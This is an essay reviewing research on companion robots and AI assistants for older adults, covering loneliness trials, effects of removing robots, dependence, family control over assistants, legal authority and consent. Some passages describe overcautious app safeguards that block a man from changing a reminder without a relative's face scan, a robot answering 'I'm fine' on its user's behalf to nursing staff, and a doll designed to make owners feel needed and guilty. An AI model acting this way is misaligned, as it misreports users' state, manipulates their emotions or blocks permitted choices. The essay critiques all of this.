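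### New York's pilot and a missing trial

New York State's Office for the Aging announced in 2022 that it would offer ElliQ to more than 800 older people. It later reported what Broadbent and colleagues call a 95% reduction in loneliness. This apparently means that 95% of respondents reported some reduction, not that loneliness fell by 95%. There were 107 respondents, about 13% of 800, and some had already taken part in the survey of 173, so New York's result is not entirely new evidence.

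Some New York users interacted with the robot about 30 times a day. That could reflect enjoyment or dependence, but usage figures alone don't show which. Someone who uses a robot twice a day for essential medicine may depend on it more than someone who plays games with it all afternoon.

The Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) still repeats the 95% figure, crediting it to the company. The article announces the Texas study of ElliQ that was recruiting in October, which will place the robot in people's homes for about eight weeks. The lead researcher, Melissa Morrow, says that if ElliQ doesn't fit into someone's life, that will also count as a finding. The announcement mentions no comparison group and no follow-up after the robot is removed.

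Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* (NCT03972787) is the registry entry for an earlier randomised trial, at Baycrest in Canada and a partner in San Francisco, that included both a comparison group and a follow-up after the robot was returned. Half of the participants would have the ElliQ robot for eight weeks while the other half waited. The first half would then return it, and researchers would measure them again at week 18, about two months later. The trial's three measurements could have shown whether people ended up lonelier than they began.

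The registry lists the trial as completed with 54 of a planned 100 participants. It shows no results, and none appear to have been published elsewhere. This doesn't necessarily mean the results were bad, since the trial may have been too small to be informative.

Broadbent and colleagues called for randomised trials in 2024 without mentioning this one. That summer, Demaitre (2024) quoted Broadbent in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* as saying that the company had primarily run the survey study itself and that a randomised trial was the next step. Demaitre also wrote that the survey had "randomized controls", but the published study describes no control group.

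### Trials with a comparison group

A trial in and around Tokyo gives a better idea of how much a talking robot can reduce loneliness. Murayama and Takase, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (2025), randomly assigned 73 people to have a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks or to go without one. All were lonely, lived alone and had no cognitive impairment. The analysis covered 68 people, 34 in each group, with an average age of 82. All but four were women.

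| Outcome | Change with the robot | Change without it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (20 to 80) | −3.7 | −0.6 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
| Well-being (0 to 25) | +2.1 | +0.1 | +1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Depression (0 to 24) | −2.0 | −0.7 | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.7) |
| Contacts with other people per month | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

The robot reduced loneliness by about 0.3 standard deviations, a small effect. When Murayama and Takase planned the trial, they treated a 7-point difference as meaningful, based on an earlier trial of a robot seal. They found a difference less than half that size, and even the upper end of their interval was below 7 points. They detected no effect on depression, laughter or self-rated health.

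The row on contacts shows that, on average, people with robots did not stop seeing other people, which is a common fear. But participants had about 37 contacts a month, so the interval is also consistent with a fall of about a fifth. Four weeks is also a short time for people to drift away from friends.

Trained operators, working in shifts around the clock, answered participants' voice messages by typing replies that BOCCO emo spoke. Relatives could send messages too. Murayama and Takase expect the results to apply to automatic robots, because users of those describe similar experiences. That seems optimistic, since some participants said they felt reassured because the conversation resembled talking to a person. The trial may mostly show that lonely people feel somewhat better when a kind stranger answers them several times a day.

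SECOM, the company that provided the service, funded the trial, and its staff delivered the robots and questionnaires. They collected the final questionnaire when they took the robot away, so the trial has no data on how participants felt after it was gone.

Longer studies suggest that benefits may fade. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a South Korean study of Hyodol, a talking doll for older people, depressive symptoms had fallen after three months, but the improvement was gone at six. The evidence in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) is also mixed. It includes a two-month controlled study of an AI care robot, with 30 users and 30 people in a comparison group, that found effects on isolation, loneliness and depression, as well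 as Hyodol data in which the changes were not statistically significant.

The evidence on robot pets is no clearer. *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions* (Rebola and Malle, 2021) followed 19 people with robot pets for six months and found no fall in loneliness or depression, but the participants had little of either to begin with. In a small randomised trial covered by Psychiatric News in *Robotic pets may improve positive affect in community dwelling older adults*, the researchers interviewed only the caregivers. The researchers suggest that the next study compare the robot with an ordinary stuffed animal to show whether the electronics add anything.

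Fading benefits matter for dependence because people may stay attached to a device after it stops helping them. For example, a doll might no longer lift a woman's mood after six months, but losing it could still upset her.

### What happened when researchers took a robot away

RoBoHoN is a humanoid robot about 20 cm tall that chats, sings, and gives the weather and news. The version in the Osaka studies sat on its stand and moved its head and arms. For *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023), Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues lent it to 13 people for one to four months. The participants' average age was 83, and many had some cognitive decline. The team questioned them when it collected the robot and again two months later.

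Twelve of the 13 said they had felt lonely without the robot. Nine got over this within a week, often because something else needed their attention, such as housework or an eye problem. The other three took a month or more. After two months, one of them still thought about the robot roughly seven times a day, and a neighbour had lent her a talking thermometer shaped like an animal as a substitute. None of the 13 regretted having had the robot.

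The most worrying case was a woman in a nursing home who had often screamed before she had the robot. Once it was gone, she did so more often, especially at night. Her caregiver realised only then how much it had calmed her, and thought staff should not bring it back if they would have to take it away again.

Most people said in interviews that they had adjusted within days, but agreement with "I feel lonely", on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.77 when the robot left to 2.77 two months later (p = 0.009). They may have stopped missing the robot itself but still missed having company. Relatives and staff noticed much less change, and their average rating rose only from 2.53 to 2.80. A family that judges by appearances may therefore underestimate how much a robot's removal has affected someone.

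This rise may be evidence of emotional dependence, or it may only show that a benefit ended. Yamazaki and colleagues did not measure everyone's loneliness before the robot arrived. If people started at 2.8, the robot made them less lonely for a while and they then returned to where they started. If they started at 1.8, having and losing the robot left them lonelier than before. The study also had no comparison group, so the season, illness or the pandemic could have caused some of the change.

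The study probably missed some of the most attached people. Of the 18 people who began it, two withdrew and three bought the same model of robot when they had to return theirs. Yamazaki and colleagues excluded all five because they had no data on these people's lives without the robot.

Some participants also seemed to gain skills rather than lose them. RoBoHoN used to ask the woman in the nursing home to open her curtains and get up on time, and she kept doing both after it had gone. Another participant said she had become more open with people and had stayed that way. These are single reports, but they suggest that a prompt can build a habit as well as replace one. This may depend on the task, because opening the curtains is the same every morning and daylight is a cue, whereas a doctor may change the dose or timing of a medicine and nothing in the room would remind the person of the change.

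### Eighteen months with RoBoHoN

Nagata and colleagues followed five women aged 85 to 90 for much longer. All lived alone and had either mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis (delusions or hallucinations that begin late in life). They had RoBoHoN for two to five months, went without it for two months, and then had it for another 18 months. Some of the women may also have been in Yamazaki and colleagues' study, which used the same robot in the same region and shared several researchers.

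The table shows their loneliness on the scale from 20 to 80 that the Tokyo trial also used.

| Participant | Just before the 18 months | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 87, psychosis | 51 | 43 | 39 | 45 | 48 |
| Aged 85, impairment with Parkinson's disease | 39 | 44 | 43 | 42 | 35 |
| Aged 90, impairment with Lewy bodies | 45 | 29 | 30 | 22 | 33 |
| Aged 85, psychosis | 47 | 42 | 46 | 43 | 45 |
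| Aged 86, impairment with Alzheimer's disease | 34 | 22 | 24 | 28 | 26 |
| Average | 43.2 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 37.4 |

Nagata and colleagues conclude that the scales show no consistent improvement. This is fair for the measures taken together, since depression scores ended higher in three of the five women, including one whose doctors attributed the rise to her worsening kidney disease. But much of the early fall in loneliness seems to have lasted, although they write that it did not. In their data, all five women were less lonely at 18 months than at the start, by an average of almost six points. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, there would have been about a 1 in 16 chance of all five moving in the same direction.

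However, the team took the first scores at the end of the two-month break, just before it brought the robot back. Yamazaki and colleagues found that people were lonelier at that stage. The women's scores may have been high partly because they had lost the robot. If so, some of the improvement came from reversing a loss that the study had caused. The pandemic and ordinary events also changed how much company the women had. The woman with Alzheimer's disease, for example, went to day care more often and saw more of her family.

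The break therefore shows only that five very old women with memory or psychiatric problems could give up a robot for two months and then live with it again for a year and a half. We can't tell whether they missed it, because Nagata and colleagues report no scores from the end of the first phase to compare with those at the end of the break. They also report none from after the final removal, when withdrawal might have been hardest.

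Four of the five people wanted to keep the robot at the end. The fifth, who had Alzheimer's disease, turned it down because its conversation was repetitive, although she valued its news and weather. Wanting to keep the robot is weak evidence of dependence, since people also want to keep things they like but don't depend on. One woman used to put a cooling pack beside the robot after it mentioned the heat, which is better evidence that she was attached to it.

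Partway through the study, the team replaced its customised robots with identical-looking retail models. The count of days since the robot was first switched on restarted at zero, which confused one of the women with psychosis. Nagata and colleagues recommend preserving such details when replacing a device, and planning from the start how to withdraw it.

### Talking dolls and LLM companions

RoBoHoN used fairly limited conversation software, and its users complained most about slow, irrelevant or repetitive answers. A large language model could fix some of this, which might also make a robot harder to give up. There is little evidence on this so far. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) describes a study in which 17 older people in London tried such a robot in focus groups and eight people with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka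 had it at home for a week. Participants saw some value in it for lonely people, but wanted control over it and worried that it might replace human contact. The study examined whether people would accept the robot, and a week is too short to show whether they would come to depend on it.

About 14,500 Hyodol AI dolls are in use in South Korea, according to their maker. Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) reports that local authorities supply many of them to people who live alone. The dolls can converse using ChatGPT and also follow scripts that the maker wrote after interviewing older people.

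One user, 78-year-old Bang Chun-ja, says she prefers her Hyodol doll to people. She has had a difficult divorce, sees little of her daughter and became severely depressed after back surgery. "When I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt," she told the reporter. Her isolation began before she had the doll. She used to spend hours alone staring at the ceiling, and without the doll she may have continued to. The doll might still make her less likely to try people again, but one interview can't show whether it does.

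The doll's design is more concerning. Kim Ji-hee, who runs the company, made the doll seem dependent on its owner because many older Koreans spent their lives providing for a family and feel empty when nobody needs them. When the owner comes home, the doll may say it has waited all day and ask to come along next time. It also asks for pats and snacks.

A care manager in the study by Yamazaki and colleagues thought that looking after RoBoHoN had raised one woman's self-esteem. But an owner who feels guilty about leaving a doll alone may go out less, and some RoBoHoN users worried about leaving the robot at home. The doll's greeting could be just as warm without mentioning how long it had waited. Researchers could test whether the wording matters by giving each greeting to half the owners and counting how often they go out, but nobody appears to have done so.

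### When the company ends the service

In the Osaka studies, people knew the robot was on loan. Owners of commercial robots may get less warning. Sony stopped repairing its first generation of Aibo robot dogs in 2014, and some Japanese owners later held Buddhist funerals for theirs. In 2019, owners of Jibo, a talking tabletop robot for families, heard from the robot that its servers would soon shut down. In December 2024, the company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its robot for children, would stop working.

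These cases show that companies do abandon companion robots, but there appears to be no study of how these shutdowns affected older owners. The closest evidence is from Yamazaki and colleagues, whose participants mostly recovered within a week. A commercial shutdown may be harder on owners. The participants had the robot for about four months at most, they had agreed to return it, and researchers came back to ask how they were, none of which would apply to an owner whose robot stops working after five years.

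Individual users can also lose their robot when a pilot project loses its funding or when they move into a care home that doesn't allow the device. This probably happens far more often than a company closing, and it attracts no news coverage.

### Are assistants like glasses?

Few people would call depending on glasses a loss of autonomy, and many wearers could not drive, read a label or live alone without them. An assistant can support independence in the same way. After their second service dog died, a New Hampshire couple turned to a robot that prompts the husband to eat and exercise, the Associated Press reports. They had depended on the dogs too, which helped them stay at home.

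A good argument against treating all dependence as harm is that people can depend on an assistant and still benefit from it. For example, a woman who depends completely on an assistant might live at home for three years longer than she otherwise could, even if she moves into care when it stops.

Relying on an assistant differs from relying on glasses because the user has less control over the supply. A person owns their glasses, any optician can replace them, and the manufacturer can't alter them overnight. ElliQ costs $720 a year after the enrolment fee. The company can raise that price, and an agency that provides ElliQ free can stop. Broadbent and colleagues write that the company updates the software every three to four weeks, so the robot's behaviour may change overnight. Unlike glasses, a reminder service can also fail without anyone noticing.

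It may be fairer to compare a robot with a home care worker. Care workers leave, raise their rates and behave differently from one another, and a replacement may be hard to find because the United States has a shortage of them. A robot could therefore be more dependable. But a care worker's resignation affects one or two households, while if a robot company closes, the local agency has to find help for all the company's customers at once.

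The harm from losing an assistant depends largely on what the household gave up when it arrived. If a daughter stopped phoning her father every morning because a speaker now reminds him about his tablets, he is left with neither the calls nor the reminders when the speaker stops working. If she still checks his pillbox once a week and has a printed schedule on the fridge, losing the speaker is a nuisance. Families could test this by switching the assistant off for a day or two while somebody is there to help, provided a late dose of the medicine would do no harm.

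### Could dependence weaken oversight?

Each form of dependence could interfere with a different part of oversight. A man who can't take his medicine without the assistant may be unwilling to switch it off, even if he has caught it making mistakes. A woman who has forgotten her schedule because she relies on the assistant to remember it can't judge whether a reminder is right. Someone who is fond of a robot may make excuses for its errors, or keep quiet about a fault in case somebody takes it away for repair.

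Relatives and staff can be affected too. The daughter of one RoBoHoN user told Yamazaki and colleagues that she and her mother both relied on it fully. The daughter was also the person best placed to notice if it was doing harm. In the nursing home, the robot sometimes answered for its user when staff asked her questions, saying things like "I'm fine". The user seems to have felt that it was on her side, but staff need her own answer when they ask whether she is in pain.

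No study appears to have tested whether dependence makes older people worse at catching an assistant's mistakes. Yamazaki and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Maris and colleagues, who had 14 older people meet a humanoid robot eight times over four weeks. Two became highly attached and stayed that way. Maris and colleagues warned that these two might trust the robot too much, but two people are too few to establish that. A proper test would be to plant a few harmless errors in the first month and again after a year, and see whether attached users catch fewer of them than unattached users do.

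Living with an assistant for a long time could make older people more or less dependent on it, because they also learn how it behaves. In the laboratory, older people mostly needed longer than younger people to learn how a warning system went wrong, and a year at home would give them that time. But time doesn't help everyone. One of the women with psychosis used RoBoHoN every day for 18 months, and when it stopped talking she sometimes blamed an imaginary animal that she believed was persecuting her. The woman with Alzheimer's disease also talked to hers every day, but decided that it kept repeating itself and gave it back.

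## Whose instructions does the assistant follow when family and care staff are involved?

An 81-year-old woman falls in her kitchen, gets up unhurt and tells her assistant not to mention it to her daughter. The daughter, who bought the assistant, has set it to report every fall, so it can't follow both instructions.

A simple fall detector doesn't raise this question, because it sends an alert to whatever phone number is in its settings and nobody can ask it not to send it. An LLM assistant can process a mother's request not to send her daughter a report, so its designers have to choose what it does next. It could send the report anyway, hold it back, or tell the mother that it will go out at six o'clock, which gives her time to phone her daughter first.

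Each woman has good reasons for what she wants. The mother knows that the floor was wet and that her daughter will start talking about care homes again. The daughter knows that people who have fallen once are more likely to fall again, and she has stopped phoning every evening because she relies on the reports. If the assistant withholds a report without telling her, she will assume that her mother hasn't fallen.

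### Five powers over an assistant

At least four parties may have a say in what an assistant does: the older person, a care partner, a care provider such as a home care agency, and the company that runs the service. Control over an assistant consists of several powers that different people can hold, so there may not be a single party in charge.

| Power | What it allows in the case of the fall | Who probably holds it |
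|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Deciding whether the assistant is there to catch falls, provide company or both | The daughter, who chose it, or a care provider if it is part of a care plan |
| Changing settings | Switching fall reports on or off and choosing who gets them | Whoever has the password, and the company through software updates |
| Seeing data | Looking up earlier falls, or what time the mother went to bed | Anyone who can open the app, and perhaps some of the company's staff |
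| Receiving alerts | Learning about a fall soon after it happens | The daughter, and perhaps a neighbour or a call centre |
| Overriding refusals | Having the report sent although the mother said no | The daughter, if her setting outranks a spoken request |

The mother is missing from the last column, although she lives with the assistant. Nobody had to take these powers away from her, because her daughter chose the device, installed the app and picked the password. Each step probably seemed like a favour.

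A family could divide the powers differently. A neighbour with a spare key could receive alerts without being able to look up the mother's bedtime. A home care agency could set a goal of two short walks a day but not be able to make the assistant keep asking after she refuses. The power to override refusals needs the most justification, because whoever uses it acts against what she has just said.

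### Who ran the voice assistants in 26 households

In practice, these powers can move to a care partner without anyone deciding that they should. Zubatiy and colleagues describe a series of deployments with 26 pairs, each made up of an older adult with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner. The team put a voice assistant, Google Home, in their homes in three successive rounds of ten weeks. It set them no tasks, because it wanted to see what people would do with the assistant naturally. It logged 9,328 interactions, about five a day per household, and interviewed the pairs at the end. (The medication-reminder deployment took place in some of the same homes.)

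The team sorted the commands into three levels: those that worked without setup, such as asking about the weather; personalised ones, such as setting a reminder or a calendar appointment; and those that used other companies' apps, such as games. Both members of the pairs mostly used the basic functions. Those people with the impairment who had personalised functions had them largely because of their care partners. The assistant responded only to fixed phrases, which were hard to learn, and care partners tended to do the tasks themselves instead of continuing to teach the phrases.

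Care partners therefore operated the assistant as well as helping the other person. Many were older adults themselves and were finding it harder to keep up. But when they got a function working, they said they felt relieved and had less supervising to do. Running the assistant had replaced some of the work of watching the person. That is worthwhile for a reminder that somebody sets once and leaves alone for a year, but not for a medicine schedule that changes every week.

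Zubatiy and colleagues treated each pair as a single unit, so they counted a care partner's frequent use of the assistant as a success for the person with the impairment, even if that person never spoke to it. This makes sense if the aim is to keep a household running. It could also hide a loss of control, because a man whose wife made every decision about the assistant would look well served.

Google also had some power in these homes. Users wanted the assistant to remember earlier conversations, but the researchers told them not to reveal important personal details, because the company would receive them. The couple could not have changed that with any setting they agreed on.

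### When software requires a relative's approval

Some newer systems are designed to give relatives authority. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 31 people who had mild or moderate cognitive impairment about health apps and chatbots that use generative AI. Seven doctors and seven relatives also answered questions about 14 other people, most of whom had severe impairment.

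A 60-year-old man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder. The app required a family member to confirm the change and would not proceed without scanning a second person's face. Another man, aged 70, got a message telling him not to decide alone and to show the advice to his daughter. She read it and told him what to do. A 68-year-old woman saw a warning that she should leave a matter to her family. She didn't fully understand the warning, but she stopped.

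Approval can prevent serious mistakes, and the doctors liked that an identifiable person was accountable. But a face scan is too strict a requirement for changing a reminder. If the man lives alone, he may have to wait for a visitor before he can move it from eight o'clock to nine. It would be better to let him choose any time that is safe for the medicine and require approval only for other times.

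Meng and colleagues conclude that such safeguards support people with severe impairment but can restrict those with mild impairment, almost all of whom described tensions between safety and their own autonomy. The conclusion about mild impairment is well supported because the people affected spoke for themselves. The conclusion about severe impairment is weaker because doctors and relatives, who don't have to ask permission themselves, described all 11 people in that group. Meng and colleagues also warn that conflicts become harder to see as people lose the ability to notice a restriction or object to it. A lack of complaints may therefore mean that a user is content or that they are unable to complain.

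### Who should the agent work for?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere have asked older Americans whose side an AI agent should take. Participants discussed a series of short illustrated stories about possible technology, a method designers call speed dating. In one story, a woman with memory problems insists on driving and tells her son that stopping at a green light was a one-time incident. The agent then mentions two more incidents from the same week. In another, a man who has wandered off before tries to leave the house, and the agent locks the door and messages his wife.

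The team published two studies, both with people recruited largely in lower-income areas.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy older adults | 18, aged 62 to 90 | 16, aged 64 to 84 |
| Older adults with early decline or memory problems | 10, aged 60 to 78 | 9, aged 60 to 83 |
| Their caregivers | 10, aged 20 to 70 | 9, aged 20 to 80 |
| Main question | Who should the agent work for? | How far should it intervene, and who controls it? |

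Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* that people expected the agent to work for the older person at first and to shift gradually towards working for the caregivers as the person's memory declined. Healthy participants wanted it to decide as they would themselves, while those already in decline preferred it to decide as their caregivers would and worried more about being a burden.

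The answers also depended on whether people had children. Parents expected the agent to side with their children as they declined. People without children imagined a closer relationship with the agent and were readier to hand control to it directly. Their preference is understandable, but it would give an agent the most power in homes where the fewest people could check what it was doing.

*Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between healthy participants and those with memory problems. Healthy participants wanted to control the agent and have it stay in the background. Those with memory problems more often wanted it to act and speak for them. One 70-year-old woman imagined it giving information to her doctors, lawyer and financial adviser once she was "not there mentally anymore". Caregivers mostly wanted to make the final decisions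 themselves.

Both studies support having an agent do more as memory declines, but they differ on whose wishes it should follow. In the 2024 study, people in decline wanted it to decide as their caregivers would, while in the 2025 study they wanted an advocate, apparently because they feared that the people deciding for them might not know or respect their wishes. An agent can do both only while the older person and the caregiver want the same thing, which is not the case for the mother who has fallen and her daughter.

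Participants in the 2025 study also hoped that an agent would be a neutral advocate. One had a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without asking her. The friend was afraid of losing her son's love if she found another lawyer. The participant thought an agent could object for her, and nobody could accuse it of self-interest. But if the son pays for the agent and controls its settings, it may be no more independent than the lawyer.

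Participants in both studies were reacting to imagined futures, not living with an agent that reported on them, and people may feel differently about a locked door when they are trying to open it themselves. The comparison between the groups in 2025 has further problems. Healthy participants saw stories about healthy characters, while the others saw the same stories about characters with memory problems, so the groups may have disagreed partly because they were judging different situations. The people with memory problems also answered alongside their caregivers, which may have made it harder to say that the agent should stand up to caregivers.

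The groups also overlapped more than their names suggest. Participants classified themselves, and seven of the 16 in the healthy group reported memory problems on a questionnaire, as did five of the nine caregivers. Six of the nine caregivers were 65 or older. An agent that switched to following the caregiver's instructions could therefore be relying on someone who also had memory problems.

### What people hide from their children

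Families already have rules about who may know what. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten older people who reported cognitive decline, each with someone who helped them. Half of the helpers were friends or neighbours. The researchers met each pair three times, about a week apart, and asked how the pair arranged rides, meals and errands.

Older people often hid from their adult children how much help they were getting. An 86-year-old woman who had a catheter and used a power wheelchair needed help putting on her trousers every morning. She left her front door unlocked so that a neighbour could come in and help. Her son didn't know. He worked full time and had three college-age children, and she wanted to stay independent of him for as long as she could.

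She and the others told each helper roughly what that helper needed to know.

| Helper | What the helper learned | What the older person kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour giving a lift | The time and the destination | The reason for the appointment, and who else was helping |
| Neighbour running bank errands | Sensitive personal details, with cheques and cash left by the door | Access to the bedroom |
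| Adult son | That his mother was managing | That she needed help to get dressed |

Many apps would probably group all these people as "family and friends". That would undo the woman's arrangement, because her son could learn what she had told only her neighbours. A setting that shared information with relatives but not neighbours would be even worse for her, since she trusted the neighbours with more.

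Secrecy had drawbacks, however, because a relative who knew about a problem might have been able to help. The people in the study skipped meals, put off bathing because they feared a fall, and cancelled doctor's appointments when a ride was too much trouble. Some homes were so cluttered that they were hard to walk through. Lee and colleagues think these small compromises, which people made to stay at home, may have meant they would have to leave sooner.

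Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent could first send a nearby friend one small practical request, and only later send distant relatives a brief summary. The researchers deliberately didn't ask participants to imagine agents, so nobody knows whether the participants would accept this. Only one of the ten helpers in the study was an adult child, so it provides little evidence about how children feel when they find out.

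Helpers also sometimes conceal the help they give. A 64-year-old man proudly showed the researchers his alarms and calendar entries while his wife mouthed "no". She later whispered that he often missed essential things, which she dealt with herself so that he could keep his role. An assistant would undermine that role if it announced each of her corrections, but it would be giving his doctor false information if it said he was managing alone.

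An assistant can also reveal something without sending an alert. For *Not in the Café*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues ran focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 in an American independent living facility. In one of their stories, an AI companion tells a woman, in front of her visiting family, that she hasn't been to a community event for over a week. One resident called this "tattling" and said residents hadn't moved there to report to their families. Another would have welcomed public praise for going to yoga. Privacy settings in an app don't help much if the assistant talks aloud when the wrong person is in the room.

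People may also object more to data sharing than to data collection. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 80 older adults used a voice assistant for three days and then answered questions about their data. They were generally more comfortable with the assistant using their data to personalise support than with it sharing the data with clinicians or care partners, though this varied with the type of data. The sharing was hypothetical, and the participants were fairly used to technology. Viranda and colleagues caution that the answers don't show greater trust in AI than in people.

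They recommend separate permissions that the user can change, so that someone could let an assistant use their sleep data but not include it in summaries for a care partner. Similarly, the mother who slipped could have the assistant call her daughter at once if she was hurt or didn't answer, but mention falls she got up from only if there were three in a month. The daughter would need to know this rule, because hearing nothing would no longer mean there had been no falls.

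### What legal authority a daughter would have

Holding the password or paying for the device doesn't give the daughter legal authority over her mother. The basis for that authority varies from place to place. Texas, where UTMB is studying ElliQ, is a useful example because it has three arrangements.

A power of attorney is a document in which a person chooses someone to act for them. Texas uses separate documents for money and for medical decisions. The financial one can take effect immediately or only if the person becomes incapacitated, and the standard form lets the signer choose which subjects it covers, such as banking and property. A medical power of attorney takes effect only after a doctor certifies in writing that the person is not competent to make the decision. Even then, the person can revoke it, and doctors may not rely on it to give a treatment the person objects to.

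Before a court appoints a guardian, a judge must find clear and convincing evidence that the person is incapacitated and must consider whether less restrictive alternatives would work. The guardianship can cover all decisions or only certain ones. The court reviews it every year, and the person can ask for their rights back by writing the judge an informal letter.

A supported decision-making agreement leaves every decision with the person. A supporter helps them get information, understand their options and tell others what they have decided. In 2015 Texas became the first American state to recognise these agreements in law. They are for adults with disabilities, which can include dementia.

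None of these laws was designed for AI assistants, but each suggests a different set of permissions.

| Arrangement | Permissions that would fit it |
|---|---|
| Supported decision-making | The supporter sees what the person agrees to share and can explain it, but changes settings only when the person asks. No power to override. |
| Financial power of attorney | The chosen person approves purchases and manages subscriptions. No automatic access to health data or fall reports. |
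| Medical power of attorney | Once it is in effect, the chosen person sees the health data needed for a treatment decision. Access ends if the older person recovers the ability to decide. |
| Guardianship | The guardian has only the powers that the court order grants, and the permissions expire unless the court renews the order. |

If the mother has decision-making capacity (the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time), none of these arrangements should let her daughter overrule her about the fall. A power of attorney lets the daughter act for her mother, but doesn't take away her mother's right to decide for herself. Guardianship would take that right away, but a court shouldn't impose it on someone who can manage her own affairs. The daughter's setting therefore controls what the assistant does, even though it probably has no legal force.

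The question is harder when a mother can no longer weigh the risk. Even then, it isn't obvious whether a financial or a medical power of attorney covers a fall report, since the report is neither a purchase nor a medical treatment. Families could avoid some of this uncertainty if, when they sign a power of attorney, they also write down who should receive information from monitoring devices.

The 70-year-old woman who wanted an AI agent to coordinate her advisers also wanted her legal papers to include it. In Texas, the AI agent couldn't hold her medical power of attorney, because the holder must be an adult. But she could leave written instructions about how her family should use the AI agent and what it should tell them.

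### Fixing authority in advance

She compared such instructions to a will, which a person has to make while they still have their mental faculties. A 69-year-old man with memory problems in the same study said that if he started making frequent spending mistakes, his children needed to know. Rules like this, made in advance, respect the person's own judgement and spare the family an argument during a crisis.

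People who don't expect to need help are unlikely to write detailed instructions about it in time. Many healthy participants in Chang and colleagues' 2025 study didn't want an agent yet, and some thought that accepting one would make decline more likely. One 71-year-old man insisted that he never forgot to pay bills, although he had reported memory problems on the questionnaire.

Rules can also go out of date. A woman who asks the assistant at 75 to tell her daughter everything may want the opposite at 81, after the two have quarrelled. While she has capacity, this is an ordinary change of mind and the assistant should follow the new instruction, so she needs an easy way to give it. An annual reminder to review the rules would help, perhaps on the day of her flu vaccination.

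### Letting authority shift with ability

Authority could instead move as the person's measured ability declines. This wouldn't require anyone to predict the future, and it matches what participants in Chang and colleagues' 2024 study expected. But a person or program would have to decide when authority should move, and Chang and colleagues don't specify how.

An automatic test of whether people can still manage their assistant's settings safely would make many mistakes even if it was quite accurate. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant and 50 of them can no longer manage its settings safely. A test that identifies 90% of those 50 people and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 45 people correctly and about 48 wrongly. If everyone flagged lost control of their assistant, more than half of them would lose it by mistake. A flag could reasonably lead to a conversation with a doctor, but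 it shouldn't change anyone's permissions by itself.

A single score also measures the wrong thing, because someone who can no longer follow a bank statement may still know whom she wants to tell about a fall. Each power would need its own test, and failing one shouldn't affect the rest.

Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, propose that a household agent mediate between the people it serves. Their results are hard to rely on, because the abstract gives a fairness score of 90% and the introduction gives 82%. Mediation also suits some conflicts better than others. If one person wants bright lights and another wants them dim, a compromise is fair because they share the room. But information about the mother's fall is primarily hers, so her daughter's wishes shouldn't automatically get equal weight.

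Relatives know the person best, but they may hesitate or have interests of their own. One participant in the 2025 study had a 92-year-old mother-in-law who kept driving after knocking off about four side mirrors. Her children apparently said nothing. She stopped only when a mechanic told her the car couldn't pass inspection. The mechanic had no stake in the family's arguments and could make a decision about the car without judging the woman's mind. A pharmacist who sets safe hours for a medicine could play a similar role.

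A relative who wants control could also manufacture evidence of decline. Someone with the password could move the medication reminders to times when the older person is usually out, then point to the missed tablets. In another of the 2025 stories, an agent warns a woman that she has been giving her niece unusually large sums of money. If the niece managed the agent, she could switch that warning off. The person who would gain control should therefore not be the only one who can trigger the change or the only one who receives the alerts.

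Any shift in control also has to be reversible. An older person with an infection can be badly confused one week and much better the next. If her daughter takes over the settings while she is confused, control should return to her after a fixed period unless someone independent confirms that she still can't manage them. She should also be able to object just by telling the assistant, and the objection should go to someone other than her daughter.

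The two proposals work better together. While she is well, the mother could choose which powers may shift, who has to agree and how long the change lasts. For example, she could let her daughter receive all fall reports if her doctor and an old friend both think the mother can no longer judge the risk, and have them review the decision every three months. This takes more effort than ticking a box in an app, and it requires at least three people she trusts. Someone without children or close friends would need a professional or a local agency to fill those roles, and would probably have to pay for it.

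## What counts as consent when memory and judgement decline?

A woman who decides in advance who may take over her assistant understands what she is agreeing to. Many people with dementia get an assistant later than that, when a relative or social worker brings one to their home. That relative or social worker has to find out whether the person agrees, and keep checking, because both the person and the assistant will change.

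### What one signature covers

Suppose a 77-year-old man with mild memory loss signs a consent form for a talking companion robot. His signature shows that he agreed that day to the robot as it was then. Three years later he may have forgotten the form, and the robot may do different things. One such robot, ElliQ, gets 13 to 17 software updates a year. An assistant that learns also collects information he never decided to give it, such as how often he gets up at night.

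To agree knowingly, he would need to understand at least five things, and each of them can change after he signs.

| What he needs to understand | A question that would check it | How it could change later |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot is and who operates it | "Who is talking when it talks?" | The company replaces staff with software, or adds staff. |
| What it records | "Can it hear us now?" | An update starts using the camera. |
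| Who gets the information | "Who finds out if you stay in bed all day?" | His daughter adds his doctor to the app. |
| What it does without asking | "Could it phone someone by itself?" | It becomes able to book or buy things. |
| How to stop it | "Can you show me how to turn it off?" | He forgets, or the control moves to an app. |

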